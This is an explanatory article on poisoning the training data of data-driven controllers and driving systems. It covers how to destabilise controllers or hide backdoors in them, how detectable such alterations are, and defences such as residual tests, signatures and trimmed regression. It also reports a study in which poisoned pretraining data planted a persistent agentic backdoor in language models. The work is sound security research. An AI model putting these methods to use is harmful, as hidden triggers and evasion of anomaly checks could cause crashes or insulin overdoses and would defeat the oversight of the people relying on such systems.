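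A plant that can survive the attack won't necessarily do so, though. Engineers commonly choose a gain by trading off the remaining error against the effort of correcting it. For the plant that looks like $-0.1x + u$, this gives a gain between 0 and 0.1, and the real loop settles slowly. The earlier plant with the factor 1.2 does worse. With $\delta = -1$ it looks like $0.2x + u$, which seems to need little control, so the same trade-off gives a gain between −0.2 and 0. That is too weak to hold back a real deviation that grows by a fifth each step. Even $\delta = -0.3$ could be enough, because the plant would then look like $0.9x + u$, and an engineer who penalizes effort heavily might apply almost no control.

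The attacker therefore needs the full shift of 2 only to succeed against every possible engineer. Digge and colleagues suggest that an attacker who pushed only in the directions closest to instability might need much smaller changes, but they leave this for future work.

Training data can also mislead a learner without anyone editing the records. *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a defender who misleads an intruder trying to learn the most damaging attack on a system from its behaviour. While the intruder is recording, the defender adds feedback that changes how the system behaves. The records are accurate, as the meter readings were at the paper mill in Rumford, but they come from a temporarily altered system. The intruder's learning algorithm again makes no difference, because every algorithm learns from the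 same altered dynamics. However, this defender must know the system's matrices to steer the intruder towards a particular harmless attack, whereas the attacker in the theorem only wants the loop to fail and needs no model.

### The batch-reactor simulations

Digge and colleagues tested the theorem on the batch reactor that Russo and Proutiere had used, which has four state variables and two actions. They applied random inputs between −1 and 1 for 15 steps, one more than the minimum for sufficient excitation, and altered the stored states with $\delta = -2$. They then calculated a controller with De Persis and Tesi's method.

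The design software reported success, and the engineer would have seen no error in the calculation. In simulation, the controller brought the apparent plant to rest, but the real plant's state grew exponentially, with all four eigenvalues outside the unit circle.

The theorem assumes records without noise, so the researchers repeated the simulation with random errors of up to 0.05 during data collection. All four eigenvalues still ended up outside the stable region. At higher noise levels, they examined how large $|\delta|$ had to be to keep all four outside. Instability requires only one eigenvalue outside, so a smaller $|\delta|$ might still have made the loop unstable.

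These results confirm the algebra, but they come from a single simulated plant. Russo and Proutiere's appendix is a useful comparison because it uses the same plant and family of design methods. An attacker who knew the method could destabilise this reactor by slightly changing the inputs, whereas one who didn't know it made large changes to the states.

### Predictive control

The fundamental lemma also allows model predictive control without a model. A data-driven predictive controller keeps its log in memory while it runs. At each planning step, it looks for a combination of logged segments that first matches the last few measurements and then stays as close to the target as possible. An attacker can therefore tamper with either the stored log or the live measurements.

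Yu and colleagues chose to attack the live measurements, partly because live data get less checking than stored data, and partly because someone can disturb a sensor's surroundings even when its signal is encrypted. Their attacker looks for the small disturbance that pushes the controller's plan furthest towards a course the attacker has chosen. They simulated a linear system of two masses joined by springs and a nonlinear one, a drone flying in a circle. The drone was more sensitive, and its simulation produced the tenfold tracking error mentioned earlier. Once the disturbance stops, the controller goes back to planning from an intact log.

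A poisoned log can keep causing harm even when the live measurements are correct. In *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) simulated a cart balancing a pendulum. The log held 120 samples of the cart's position, the pendulum's angle and the cart's speed, and the attacker altered only the speeds. A standard predictive controller using this log lost control in all 20 trials, although the live measurements were correct throughout.

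Discarding the speeds worked better, but a controller that used only the positions and angles repeatedly broke the speed limit even though it followed its target well, because it had no usable record of how its actions affected speed. Shinohara and colleagues then rebuilt the true speeds by using clean live measurements to learn how speed depends on the other signals. Their reconstruction is exact only when there is no noise, and the protected records must contain enough information to determine the plant's full state.

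### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem assumes a linear plant and does not cover neural-network policies or strongly nonlinear plants. Many plants are roughly linear near their normal operating point, but a state that doubles each step soon leaves that region. Physical limits can also bound the state. If the actuator in the worked example can't push harder than 5 in either direction, the state doubles to 2, 4 and 8, then grows more slowly towards 50, which is bad but finite. Actuator limits give no such bound for a plant that is unstable without control. An insulin pump's limit is one-sided because it can stop infusing but cannot remove insulin.

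The theorem requires that sensors measure the full state and that the attacker can change all of the stored measurements, and neither condition is typical. A glucose sensor records one quantity, for example, and nobody directly measures how much insulin is still waiting under the skin. But the pendulum failed after changes to only one of its three records, so an attacker doesn't always need complete access. Shinohara and colleagues also prove that if an attacker may change some records in any way, those records cannot improve the worst-case guarantees, so an engineer might as well design from the protected records alone.

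The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that *nobody knows how the plant ought to behave*. The attacker needs no model of the plant, but the theorem works only because the engineer has none either and believes whatever the log implies. In the worked example, the true record shows a deviation of 10 shrinking to 9, and the altered record shows it jumping to −11. By the same argument about circles, a shift of 2 or more makes any plant that settles by itself look like one that doesn't. An engineer who knows only that a heated room, left alone, drifts towards the outdoor temperature would reject a log in which its temperature swings ever more widely. The theorem also assumes that the engineer puts the controller into service without first trying it on the real plant, where a state that doubles each step would be easy to notice.

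Engineers can also allow for errors in the data without knowing where the errors came from. Kaminaga and Sasahara (2025), in *Data Informativity under Data Perturbation*, derived tests for whether one controller would stabilise every plant that could have produced the records, given a limit on how far the records may be wrong. In the one-variable example, a single gain can stabilise plants whose factors span a range of 2, so the engineer can allow for a shift of almost 1 in either direction. The guarantee holds only if the alteration stays within the assumed limit. If that limit is very large, no controller passes the test and the engineer needs better data.

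*Large alterations can go unnoticed.* The simplest version of the attack treats the log as a collection of separate steps. In a continuous log, each step has to begin where the previous one ended. Digge and colleagues show that false records can satisfy this too, but the alterations then build up. For the batch reactor with $\delta = -2$, the matrices imply that the fastest-growing part of the false record increases by about 58% per step, or nearly a thousandfold over 15 steps. Rapid growth alone doesn't prove tampering, because the reactor is unstable without control and its true record also grows, though only about twentyfold. *On Tikhonov Regularization for Direct and Indirect Data-Driven LQR Control* (2026) warns against long experiments on unstable plants for this reason, since the recorded values eventually differ too much in size to compute a controller from them. Someone who knew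 roughly how fast the reactor diverges without control could tell the two records apart, but someone who had only the altered file might not be able to.

An attacker who aims for a slow controller rather than an unstable one could avoid most of these difficulties. In the earlier example, changing one logged value from 7 to 2 produced a stable but sluggish controller. This fault is much harder to notice in a short trial than a runaway state. The theorem doesn't cover it, and whether it matters depends on how much delay the plant can tolerate.

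## Detecting and resisting altered data before deployment

Before engineers design a controller from a log, they check the log for signs of broken sensors, missing stretches and impossible values. After fitting a model, they also check how well it fits. Altered records can do harm only if they get past these checks, many of which rely on residuals, the differences between the recorded values and the values the fitted model predicts.

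### What a residual test measures

Residuals are rarely all zero, because sensors are noisy and no model is exact. Engineers use a residual test to judge whether the residuals are about as large and irregular as ordinary noise would make them. The test measures how well the records agree with one another, given the form of the model, rather than how well they agree with the plant.

When the attacker in the earlier example changed the 7 to a 2 in the two-step log, the fitted model still passed exactly through both steps, so both residuals were zero before and after the change. In a log of a hundred steps, a single change of that size would stand out, because the other 99 steps would keep the fitted model close to the true plant. But if the attacker alters every step consistently, the residuals shrink again. For example, the shift of two that defeats every controller produces a log that fits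 a different linear plant perfectly.

Many standard tests assume independent samples, such as records from different patients. Successive readings from a physical system are not independent. A high glucose reading usually follows another high one, so a test that assumes independence could count twelve high readings in an ordinary hour after dinner as twelve separate anomalies. It could also miss a jump from 90 to 180 mg/dL in five minutes, since each value is normal by itself.

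A false reading also leaves a different trace in a log, because each reading ends one step and starts the next. Suppose someone raises one stored reading by 1 in the log of the plant whose deviation grows by a factor of 1.2. The step ending at that reading then finishes 1 above its predicted value, and the next step finishes 1.2 below its own. The residuals therefore contain two neighbouring errors of opposite sign, which engineers can look for by checking whether each residual is correlated with the next.

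### How detectable tampering is

*Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) analyzes several tests for detecting altered logs from linear plants with random disturbances. It shows that alterations unrelated to the plant's noise cannot lower the expected sum of squared residuals and usually raise it. An engineer who knows the normal noise level can therefore reject a log whose residuals are too large.

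This proof doesn't cover an attacker who has read the log, because such an attacker can choose alterations that depend on the noise. In simulation, though, the test detected even small alterations by one such attacker. Russo used 200 steps from a plant with four state variables and let the attacker make the residuals as large as possible, as a rough way of spoiling the fit.

Another test detects false inputs. Engineers often excite a plant with random inputs, and someone could replace the recorded inputs with different random numbers from the same distribution. Checking the inputs alone would not reveal the change. But the false inputs are unrelated to the plant's recorded behaviour, so the fitted effect of an input tends towards zero as the log gets longer. Russo proposed comparing the fit with and without the inputs using an F-statistic, which is high when the inputs help to explain the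 plant's behaviour. For a simulated one-variable plant, the F-statistic was 29 with the true inputs and 0.6 with the false ones after 100 steps, and 233 and 0.15 after 1,000 steps. When the noise was ten times as strong, even 1,000 genuine steps scored only 0.84, so an engineer using this test would have suspected a genuine log.

Russo also searched for alterations that would evade detection. In simulated logs of 500 steps, some greatly changed the fitted model while the size of the residuals, their correlation over time and an analysis of outliers all looked normal. With changes limited to 5% of the size of the signals, the error in the matrix $A$ averaged about 2 in spectral norm, the largest factor by which the error can stretch a state. *Analysis and Mitigation of Data injection Attacks against Data-Driven Control* (Anand, 2025) showed that false measurements can mislead the controller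 design without growing suspiciously large. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) proved that some alterations leave a chosen anomaly score exactly unchanged.

No test that uses only a plant's log can detect every alteration. Shinohara and colleagues proved that the altered log of one plant can be identical to the genuine log of another, so any such test must give the same result for both. This is true even if the tester knows that the attacker changed only one signal. For example, if two thermometers in one room disagree, an engineer who knows where they are can tell that something is wrong, but an engineer who has only the log can't rule out that they measure different things.

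Residual tests will catch careless tampering and many sensor faults, but they cannot rule out careful tampering. Engineers need evidence from outside the suspect records to rule it out.

### Knowledge of the plant

The easiest outside evidence to obtain is what people already know about the process. Engineers who know that insulin lowers glucose, for example, can reject records that imply the opposite. This is easier if they fit a model before designing the controller. Digge and colleagues describe the modelling phase as a natural point for validation and spotting inconsistencies. In the two-step example, the altered log gives a model in which each unit of action moves the plant by two units. Anyone who knows the actuator's strength would question that number. A direct method fits no model and yields only a gain of −0.35, which looks unremarkable.

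Checking data against prior knowledge works less well when the controlled systems, such as patients, differ widely, because engineers then have to accept a wide range of values. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, but altered records make it look like 40. Both values are ordinary, so the check would accept either. But to lower glucose by 100 mg/dL, the controller would give 2.5 units instead of 2. Narrower limits would catch this, but they would also reject genuine data from patients who fall outside them. Russo adds that prior knowledge can be biased, so engineers should combine it with statistical tests that don't depend on it.

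### New measurements from the real plant

A new experiment is probably the strongest single check, because the attacker would have to falsify the new measurements as well as the old log. It works best if the engineers compare the results with the model's predictions, rather than only checking that the controller seems to work. The sluggish controller designed from the altered log is stable and might pass a casual trial, but its first step reduces a deviation of 10 only to 8.5, while the fitted model predicts 5.

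The time and risk involved in testing a controller depend on the physical system it controls. Engineers can test a heat pump in an afternoon, and the worst outcome is a cold room, but testing an insulin-dosing algorithm exposes a person to a controller that may have been trained on altered data. Engineers also learn little from a single insulin trial, because insulin acts over hours and meals and exercise disturb the result.

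Trials also show only how a model behaves under the conditions they include. If a poisoned model misbehaves at one meal in a hundred, a trial of 30 ordinary meals has about a 74% chance of missing it. Testers can improve their chances by including unusual meals, but they have to guess which ones will trigger the fault.

Anand proposes a simpler test for detecting a constant amount added to every reading during the learning experiment. Before that experiment, the operator applies a brief pulse and waits. If the plant is stable and normally rests at zero, its readings should return to zero, but if someone is adding 10 to them, they will settle at 10. This is a passive defence, since it adds nothing to the system's communications. A larger offset doesn't necessarily do more damage. In one of Anand's simulated systems, with two state variables, an offset of 100 reduced performance no more than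 an offset of 10 did.

The pulse test needs a stable plant and a known resting point. Engineers don't know the resting point for glucose in advance, and the pulse would be a dose of insulin. A separate blood test could expose a constant error in a glucose sensor more safely.

Engineers can also make the learning experiment harder to corrupt by exciting the plant with larger actions. Suppose they estimate the effect of an action from ten steps, each with an action of size 1, and an attacker shifts one result by 1. The least-squares estimate moves by 0.1, but it would move by only 0.01 if the actions had size 10. The bound on the controller's parameters tightens for the same reason.

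This protection increases wear, uses more energy or reduces comfort in a machine, and it causes larger glucose swings in a patient. It does not protect against an attacker whose changes grow with the signals. It also does not detect tampering with the log, so it is best seen as a way to limit damage.

### Protected records

Securing the records avoids the problem of having to recognise false ones. Anand considers an attacker who intercepts sensor readings during the learning experiment and replaces them with invented ones. To invent a convincing response, this attacker has to know which inputs the operator applied. Several active defences from earlier research could deny them that knowledge:

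- In encrypted control, the sensor encrypts its readings and the controller calculates with the encrypted values, so an eavesdropper learns neither the readings nor the inputs.
- Two-way coding, multiplicative watermarking and dynamic masking disguise the signals in other ways.
- In a moving-target defence, the operator uses a scheme that the attacker would need extra knowledge to follow.
- In additive watermarking, the operator adds noise to the sensor readings and checks that the control inputs vary to match.

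Anand concludes that operators should protect the channel that carries the inputs, but bases this on the literature and doesn't test the defences in simulation. These defences would not help against a constant offset, which an attacker can add without knowing the inputs. They also protect data in transit, whereas the attacker that Digge and colleagues describe edits the file after the experiment has finished.

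Digital signatures reveal changes to stored files. The sensor or pump computes a short code from each record and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the record hasn't changed since. Provenance tracking extends this to the whole history of a dataset, including which device produced each record, who converted the units, and who removed duplicates and when. If engineers later discover that someone broke into a clinic's server, they can find the affected records and retrain the controller without them.

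Signing each record separately does not protect against deletion, because the signatures on the remaining records are still valid. To make deletions detectable, the device has to number its records or sign a summary of the whole log. Signing also creates ongoing work, since somebody must manage the keys and every legitimate correction needs its own signature. Older records have no signatures. Shinohara and colleagues assume that operators can protect only part of their data, because protecting all of it is often too expensive.

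Designers then have to decide which records to protect. Shinohara and colleagues show that engineers cannot guarantee that a signal will stay within a hard limit if its stored records can be altered, because the log is always consistent with some plant that would break the limit. They recommend protecting the records of every signal that has a safety limit. For an insulin system, that would certainly include glucose.

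A small trusted dataset can also help check a larger one. In the pendulum simulation, Shinohara and colleagues rebuilt the altered speeds using the protected positions and angles, along with clean live measurements. The controller added a tiny random signal to its commands to make the live measurements informative. In theory, this set-up is almost certain to provide enough information within 39 steps, or about four seconds. They then subtracted the rebuilt speeds from the stored ones to find the alteration. This is consistent with the proof that nobody can certify tampering from the log alone, because the live measurements came from outside the log.

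The random signal could be tiny, at most 0.0001 when the force limit was 5, only because the simulation had no noise. On a noisy plant it would have to be large enough to detect, which brings back the drawbacks of stronger excitation. Trusted datasets also tend to be small because somebody has to collect them carefully, and a small one may contain no pregnant patients or young children. Engineers then have nothing to compare those patients' records with.

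### Trimmed regression

Engineers without trusted records can still reduce the influence of the training records that fit a model worst. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) developed one such method, TRIM, in *Manipulating Machine Learning*. TRIM fits a model, keeps the records with the smallest residuals, and refits the model to those. It then selects again from all the records, and repeats the process until the fit no longer changes.

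The table lists ten hypothetical records of a patient's meals and the insulin doses that covered them. The patient needs about 1 unit per 10 grams of carbohydrate. Someone has doubled the doses for the 30-gram and 100-gram meals from 3.0 and 10.0 units. The model is a straight line through zero, and the engineer assumes that two records are false.

| Carbohydrate (g) | Recorded dose (units) | Residual, first fit | Residual, second fit |
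|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 1.9 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| 30 (altered) | 6.0 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 40 | 4.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| 50 | 4.9 | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| 60 | 6.2 | −1.5 | −0.1 |
| 70 | 6.9 | −2.1 | −0.5 |
| 80 | 8.1 | −2.2 | −0.3 |
| 90 | 8.8 | −2.7 | −0.7 |
| 100 (altered) | 20.0 | 7.2 | 9.5 |

The first fit uses all ten records and has a slope of 1.28 units per 10 grams. The altered 100-gram record and the genuine 90-gram record have the largest residuals, so the procedure drops both. The second fit, to the other eight records, has a slope of 1.05. The largest residuals now belong to the 100-gram record and the altered 30-gram record, so the procedure restores the 90-gram record and drops the 30-gram one. The third fit has a slope of 1.00, and the same two records still have the largest residuals, so the procedure stops. The dose for a 70-gram meal falls from 9.0 units under the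 first fit to 7.0 under the third. Stopping after the second fit would have kept an altered record and excluded a genuine one.

TRIM, a defence developed by Jagielski and colleagues, starts from a random selection of records instead of a fit to all of them. The researchers tested it on data about warfarin doses, loans and house prices, with false records making up as much as 20% of the training set. Its error stayed within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data. Older methods for handling outliers did much worse because the false records resembled genuine ones. On the house prices, one of these methods had more than three times the error of a model with no defence. The researchers also tried judging each record by whether adding it to the training set made predictions worse, but this failed because each false record had little effect by itself.

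The engineer has to set how many records TRIM drops. If the engineer in the example had assumed one false record, the 30-gram meal would have stayed in and the slope would have been 1.03. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested assumed shares from 0 to 10% and found that errors rose when the share was too low, because false records stayed in, and when it was too high, because TRIM also dropped genuine records containing information useful for fitting the model.

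TRIM also has a mathematical guarantee, but it applies to the best possible trimmed fit, which TRIM may not find. If there is one false record for every five genuine ones, that fit has a mean squared error at most 1.25 times that of the clean model. The guarantee covers only an unspecified four-fifths of the genuine records, and the remaining fifth could include every patient with an unusual need for insulin.

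Suspect data is harder to trim from a plant's logs than from independent records because one false reading spoils two steps. The engineer therefore has to allow for twice as many bad steps as bad readings. A predictive controller that plans from unbroken stretches of 30 steps is more vulnerable, since one false reading can fall in as many as 30 overlapping stretches.

### False majorities, false sources and rare patients

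Trimming keeps the records that fit the majority, even when the majority is false. If the attacker had doubled the doses for the six largest meals, the engineer would have been correct to have the procedure drop four records instead of six, so that a majority remained. But the six false records would have agreed with one another, so the procedure would have dropped the four genuine ones and reported a slope of 1.99.

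A signature can reveal that data was altered after signing, but not that it was false at the source. It would have certified the meter readings from the paper mill in Rumford, and it would also certify a pump's entry for a meal the patient did not eat. The table compares the defences in both cases.

| Defence | Most stored records are false | The source itself is false |
|---|---|---|
| Residual tests | Fail if the false records are consistent | Fail if the false records are consistent |
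| Known physics or physiology | Catches only implausible results | Catches only implausible results |
| Fresh experiment | Still works | Fails if it uses the same sensor |
| Stronger excitation | Fails | Fails |
| Signatures and provenance | Catch changes made after signing | Fail |
| Trusted dataset | Works if the trusted records are intact | Fails if it came from the same source |
| Trimmed regression | Fails | Works if the source supplied only a small share |

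A new experiment is most useful when it uses a different sensor from the original one. Anand notes that an attacker who controls the sensor channel could keep sending false measurements after the controller is deployed, so that the operator sees a normal response while the plant behaves abnormally. A second sensor on a separate connection would show the discrepancy.

Every method that looks for unusual records can mistake a rare patient for an attack. Suppose the ten dose records came from several people and nobody altered them, but the 30-gram and 100-gram meals belonged to someone who needs twice as much insulin. The numbers are the same, so trimmed regression drops the same two records and gives the same slope of 1.00. The model now fits everyone else well but gives this patient half the insulin they need. The same problem arises with a pump that adapts to its user, because a real change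 in the body, such as illness or pregnancy, can look like a corrupted log.

Exempting unusual patients' records from trimming would protect those patients, but it would also let an attacker disguise false records as theirs. To tell real records from false ones, someone has to check with the clinic, the device or the patient. That is practical for a trial with 50 participants, but it may be impossible for 100,000 logs from which a manufacturer has removed the names to protect privacy.

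## Learned driving systems in cars

A driving system can learn from data at every stage between its sensors and its wheels. Perception networks find lanes, signs and other road users in camera images or in scans from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Prediction models estimate where those road users will go next. A planner picks a path and a speed. A low-level controller carries out the plan, and engineers often tune its few gains from driving logs. In an end-to-end policy, one network covers most or all of these stages.

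### Whose data a car learns from

Much of the training data comes from cars on the road. Tesla's *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* describes how the company uses camera and sensor recordings to train its driver-assistance systems. According to Teslarati, Tesla trained version 12 of Full Self-Driving, an end-to-end network, on millions of video clips of people driving. An attacker could tamper with a car's data logger or, as *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes, intercept recordings during collection.

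A single car contributes very little of the training data. If a manufacturer trains on a million clips, an attacker who needs to alter 1% of them has to supply 10,000. Elon Musk has said that only about one mile in 10,000 is useful for training, so most of what a hacked car uploaded would probably never reach the training set.

Cars can also train a shared model locally and upload only the changes to its parameters. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes training an attack-detection model this way, with a server that discards updates far from the consensus. Like trimmed regression, this filtering fails if the attacker controls too many of the contributors.

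A labelling contractor has much better access to training data than a car owner. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, note that Scale AI labelled data for two public driving datasets, nuScenes and PandaSet, and that the makers of a third, BDD100K, used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Anyone who downloads a public dataset also gets its errors. Developers often enlarge such datasets with modified copies of the records. *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks* (2026) found that this can increase the number of poisoned samples in lidar data, although it might be expected to dilute an attack.

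Developers can also download a trained model and adapt it. NVIDIA reports more than 500,000 downloads of its Alpamayo driving models, which it offers with a simulator, datasets and an automatic labelling tool. According to NVIDIA's developer page, one version combines a general vision-language model of 8.2 billion parameters with a smaller part that produces actions. A developer who starts from a downloaded model depends on training data that somebody else chose, although nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with the Alpamayo models.

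Retraining on clean data may not remove a backdoor from a base model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) altered 0.1% of the text used to train language models from scratch, then trained the models further on clean data. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, still ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger appeared. Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with a driving model.

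### How a backdoor forms

An attacker could add a small yellow sticker to 100 of the stop signs in a training set of 10,000 road-sign photographs and change their labels to "speed limit". Training adjusts the network's parameters so that its answers match the labels more often. The network can't match those 100 labels from shape and lettering alone, but it can if it also responds to the sticker. Its answers on photographs without a sticker would stay the same, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the tampering.

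A hundred examples can be enough because no genuine photograph contradicts them. If the set also contained many correctly labeled stop signs with yellow stickers, the sticker would be a poor guide to the label. A large network can also fit both false and genuine records, whereas a controller with one gain ends up with a value between those that would fit each.

Researchers demonstrated backdoors in lane detectors in 2022 and 2024. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) used more natural-looking triggers, such as a patch of mud or a traffic cone. They altered 10% of about 88,000 training images. One detector's accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 75.0% to 74.2%, but when the mud appeared, it placed 74% of lane points where the attackers wanted them, 60 pixels to the side.

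The researchers then photographed real cones on closed roads by day and night. The attack's success rate on 100 of these photographs was 57%. No car used the model's output to steer, so the test shows that a real object can produce false lane lines, but not that a car would leave its lane.

Retraining the detector on clean images for 50 passes lowered the attack's success rate only from 74% to 64%. Removing 400 of the 512 neurons in the detector's last convolutional layer lowered it to 16%, but also cut accuracy on ordinary images to 21%.

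### A backdoor in cruise control and lane keeping

At the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues presented *BADControl*, an attack on the low-level controller. They targeted adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and lane keeping. For each task they tested two common designs, PID and LQR. A PID controller applies separate gains to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. An LQR controller has gains that balance the remaining error against the effort of correcting it. The researchers computed the gains directly from driving logs, using virtual reference feedback tuning for PID and the direct method of Dörfler and colleagues for LQR.

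The trigger for controllers this simple is a rhythm of pushes, because they cannot recognise a sticker or a cone. A closed loop amplifies some rhythms more than others, just as a swing goes higher when someone pushes it in time. In the earlier one-variable example, a gain of −2.1 is within the stable range and multiplies the deviation by −0.9 at each step, so the plant settles if left alone. But if it is pushed by +1 and −1 on alternate steps, the deviation builds up to 10 in each direction. With the better gain of −0.7, the same pushes cause a deviation of only 0.67 in each direction.

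Control engineers call the largest amplification at any frequency the H∞ norm:

$$\|G\|_\infty = \max_{\omega}\,|G(e^{i\omega})|,$$

where $G(e^{i\omega})$ is the ratio of the output's oscillation to the disturbance's oscillation at frequency $\omega$. With several inputs and outputs, engineers use the largest ratio in any direction. Burbano and colleagues searched for changes to the log that would make this peak as high as possible while keeping the loop stable. The result can pass a trial that would expose the runaway controllers of Digge and colleagues.

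The attacker in this scenario can read and change the recorded actions and measurements, knows how the engineers will tune the controller, and has a model of the vehicle. Burbano and colleagues suggest that someone could get this access by compromising the data loggers in test cars or by corrupting an outside data supplier. Later, the attacker also has to produce the trigger near the victim's car.

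The changes can be small. The table shows the peak amplification of the LQR lane-keeping controller, converted from decibels. This amplification is 1.0 without tampering.

| Largest change to any value, relative to the largest value in the log | 10% of values altered | 50% altered | 100% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 1.1 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.1% | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

Burbano and colleagues say the 2.5 case matches the controller in their driving experiments. Changes this small probably work because direct methods can be fragile, as they were in Russo and Proutiere's reactor simulations.

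**Cruise control.** In the CARLA driving simulator, the attacker's car repeatedly sped up and slowed down. A third car with a normal cruise controller followed it and repeated the pattern in front of the victim's car. The 140 simulations covered speeds from 72 to 104 km/h and following distances of 15 or 20 metres. When the attacker's acceleration stayed at or below 3 m/s², the victim hit the third car in 33% of runs with PID and 78% with LQR. Between 3.5 and 5 m/s², the victim crashed in every run. The same manoeuvres caused no crashes with untampered controllers.

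In one run, the victim car was still braking when the cars ahead sped up, and still accelerating, to about 100 km/h, when they slowed again. It hit the third car, which was travelling 19.5 km/h slower.

For lane keeping, the trigger was a series of patches on the road that made the measured lane position oscillate. The researchers first found the weakest disturbance that brought an untampered car to the edge of its lane. With the tampered PID controller, the same disturbance put 62% of the car's width, or about 1.3 metres, into the next lane. With LQR, the figure was 43%.

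The cruise-control attack was also tested on two small robot cars travelling at 1 m/s. The rear robot crashed in half the trials when the front one varied its speed by up to 0.25 m/s, and in all of them at 0.5 and 0.75 m/s. It never crashed with an untampered controller. This shows that the effect persists with real sensors and motors, but we can learn little about a car's tyres or brakes from a robot at walking pace.

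To see whether testers would find the backdoor, the researchers ran Acero, a program that searches for manoeuvres that cause crashes. It found one crash in 30 runs with the PID controller and none in 30 with LQR. Acero always chooses the action that brings the cars closest to a collision at the next step, but this attack works only if the gap widens first. Engineers would probably do better to vary the speed of the car ahead at a range of frequencies and measure how strongly the tested car responds. This test would reveal any peak in the response of a controller with only a few gains, which is a considerable advantage over a neural network, where a peak could go undetected.

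Burbano and colleagues tried two defences. The first penalised large values during tuning. This reduced the peak amplification for both PID controllers and for LQR lane keeping, but not for LQR cruise control, where the peak stayed at about 5.2. The second, for LQR only, builds on Kaminaga and Sasahara's work. It chooses a controller whose amplification stays below a set limit for every log that differs from the recorded one by no more than an assumed amount. In simulation, it removed the peak, prevented the crashes and barely changed normal behaviour.

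### End-to-end and vision-language driving models

Chen and colleagues put a backdoor into driving policies that learned from a fixed set of recordings in MetaDrive, another simulator. The trigger was a pattern of movement by nearby cars, such as two cars passing the victim car at the same time. In the altered recordings, which made up 10% of the data, the victim car responded by suddenly turning left or braking, and the researchers falsified the reward to match. The attacker also had to add an equal number of harmless recordings in which the traffic almost matched the trigger. Without them, a single passing car could set off the backdoor.

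A car driven by the most closely studied policy failed to reach its destination in all 100 test runs on every map when two cars passed together. Even without the trigger, the tampered policy failed in 33% of runs on the hardest map, compared with 18% for a clean policy. A simpler policy that imitated recorded driving was barely affected on that map, failing in 31% of runs with the trigger and 35% without it.

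Smoothing the recorded paths before training reduced the failure rate for sudden braking from 100% to between 21% and 31%, but did not prevent failures from the left turn. Limiting the influence of unusual training examples and adding noise did not reduce either failure rate.

The attacker has to rewrite the victim's steering and throttle commands, which a car would normally log itself. The dishonest labelling contractor the researchers imagined would therefore have to do more than supply false labels. The policies also received accurate positions from the simulator, so the experiment did not test the difficult task of perceiving other cars through cameras.

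In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a video world model, a network that predicts the next few frames of a driving scene. A separate network, trained only on clean driving data, uses these predictions to plan the car's path. In 5% of the world model's training clips, they inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames and left the next four unchanged, so the rider seemed to vanish. In 86.2% of test cases, the tampered system both erased the rider from its predictions and continued forward when it should have yielded, compared with 12.5% for a clean system.

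Shuai and colleagues did not use the planned paths to drive a simulated car, so they did not measure collisions. The backdoor was also less selective than the main result suggests, since the same failure occurred in 24.6% of cases with a rider in blue and 31.4% of cases with a yellow bicycle. Testers who checked whether ordinary riders stayed in the predicted video might well notice something wrong without trying the exact trigger.

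In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested DriveVLM, which answers questions about road scenes and suggests what to do. Their trigger combined graffiti on a wall with a question in a different language. When 2.5% to 10% of the training data was altered, the larger version gave the attacker's answer in 90% of cases on average, and its scores on ordinary questions mostly improved. The attacker would need to control both the scenery and the wording of the question, which would be difficult in a private car.

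Altering a smaller share of the training data may be enough. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports that altering 1% of a robot arm's training data made the arm complete the attacker's chosen task in 86.4% of simulated trials, while it still succeeded at 95.2% of ordinary tasks.

### From a wrong command to a collision

A false lane position can cause a swerve even if the controller works correctly. If the lane detector places every line too far to the left, the controller steers left until the car is centred between the misplaced lines.

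Burbano and colleagues assumed a lane 3.6 metres wide and a car 2.09 metres wide, which leaves about 0.75 metres on each side. If a wrong steering command accelerates the car sideways at 1 m/s², about a tenth of gravity, the car reaches the line in 1.2 seconds. If the driver reacts after 1.5 seconds, the car is already over the line and moving sideways at 1.5 m/s. An equally gentle correction takes another 1.5 seconds to stop that movement. By then the car is about 1.5 metres into the next lane and, at 108 km/h, has travelled 90 metres forward since the wrong command. A sharper correction would reduce how far the car strays but could cause a skid.

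Failing to brake leaves about as little time. At 50 km/h, a car that can slow at 8 m/s² needs 12 metres to stop, so it must start braking within 1.3 seconds to avoid hitting a stationary rider 30 metres ahead. Braking without a reason is dangerous because of the car behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 72 km/h, 15 metres apart, when the first brakes at 6 m/s². If the second brakes equally hard one second later, they still collide three seconds after the first began braking.

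### Sensors, test tracks and emergency brakes

Extra sensors help when the backdoor is in one perception network. A radar would still detect the rider that the video model erased, and the car could brake if its software gave the radar enough weight. But the radar must be able to trigger braking independently, because altered training data can teach a network that combines all the sensors to ignore the radar too. Extra sensors would not help in the cruise-control attack, because the distance readings were correct and the controller responded to them badly.

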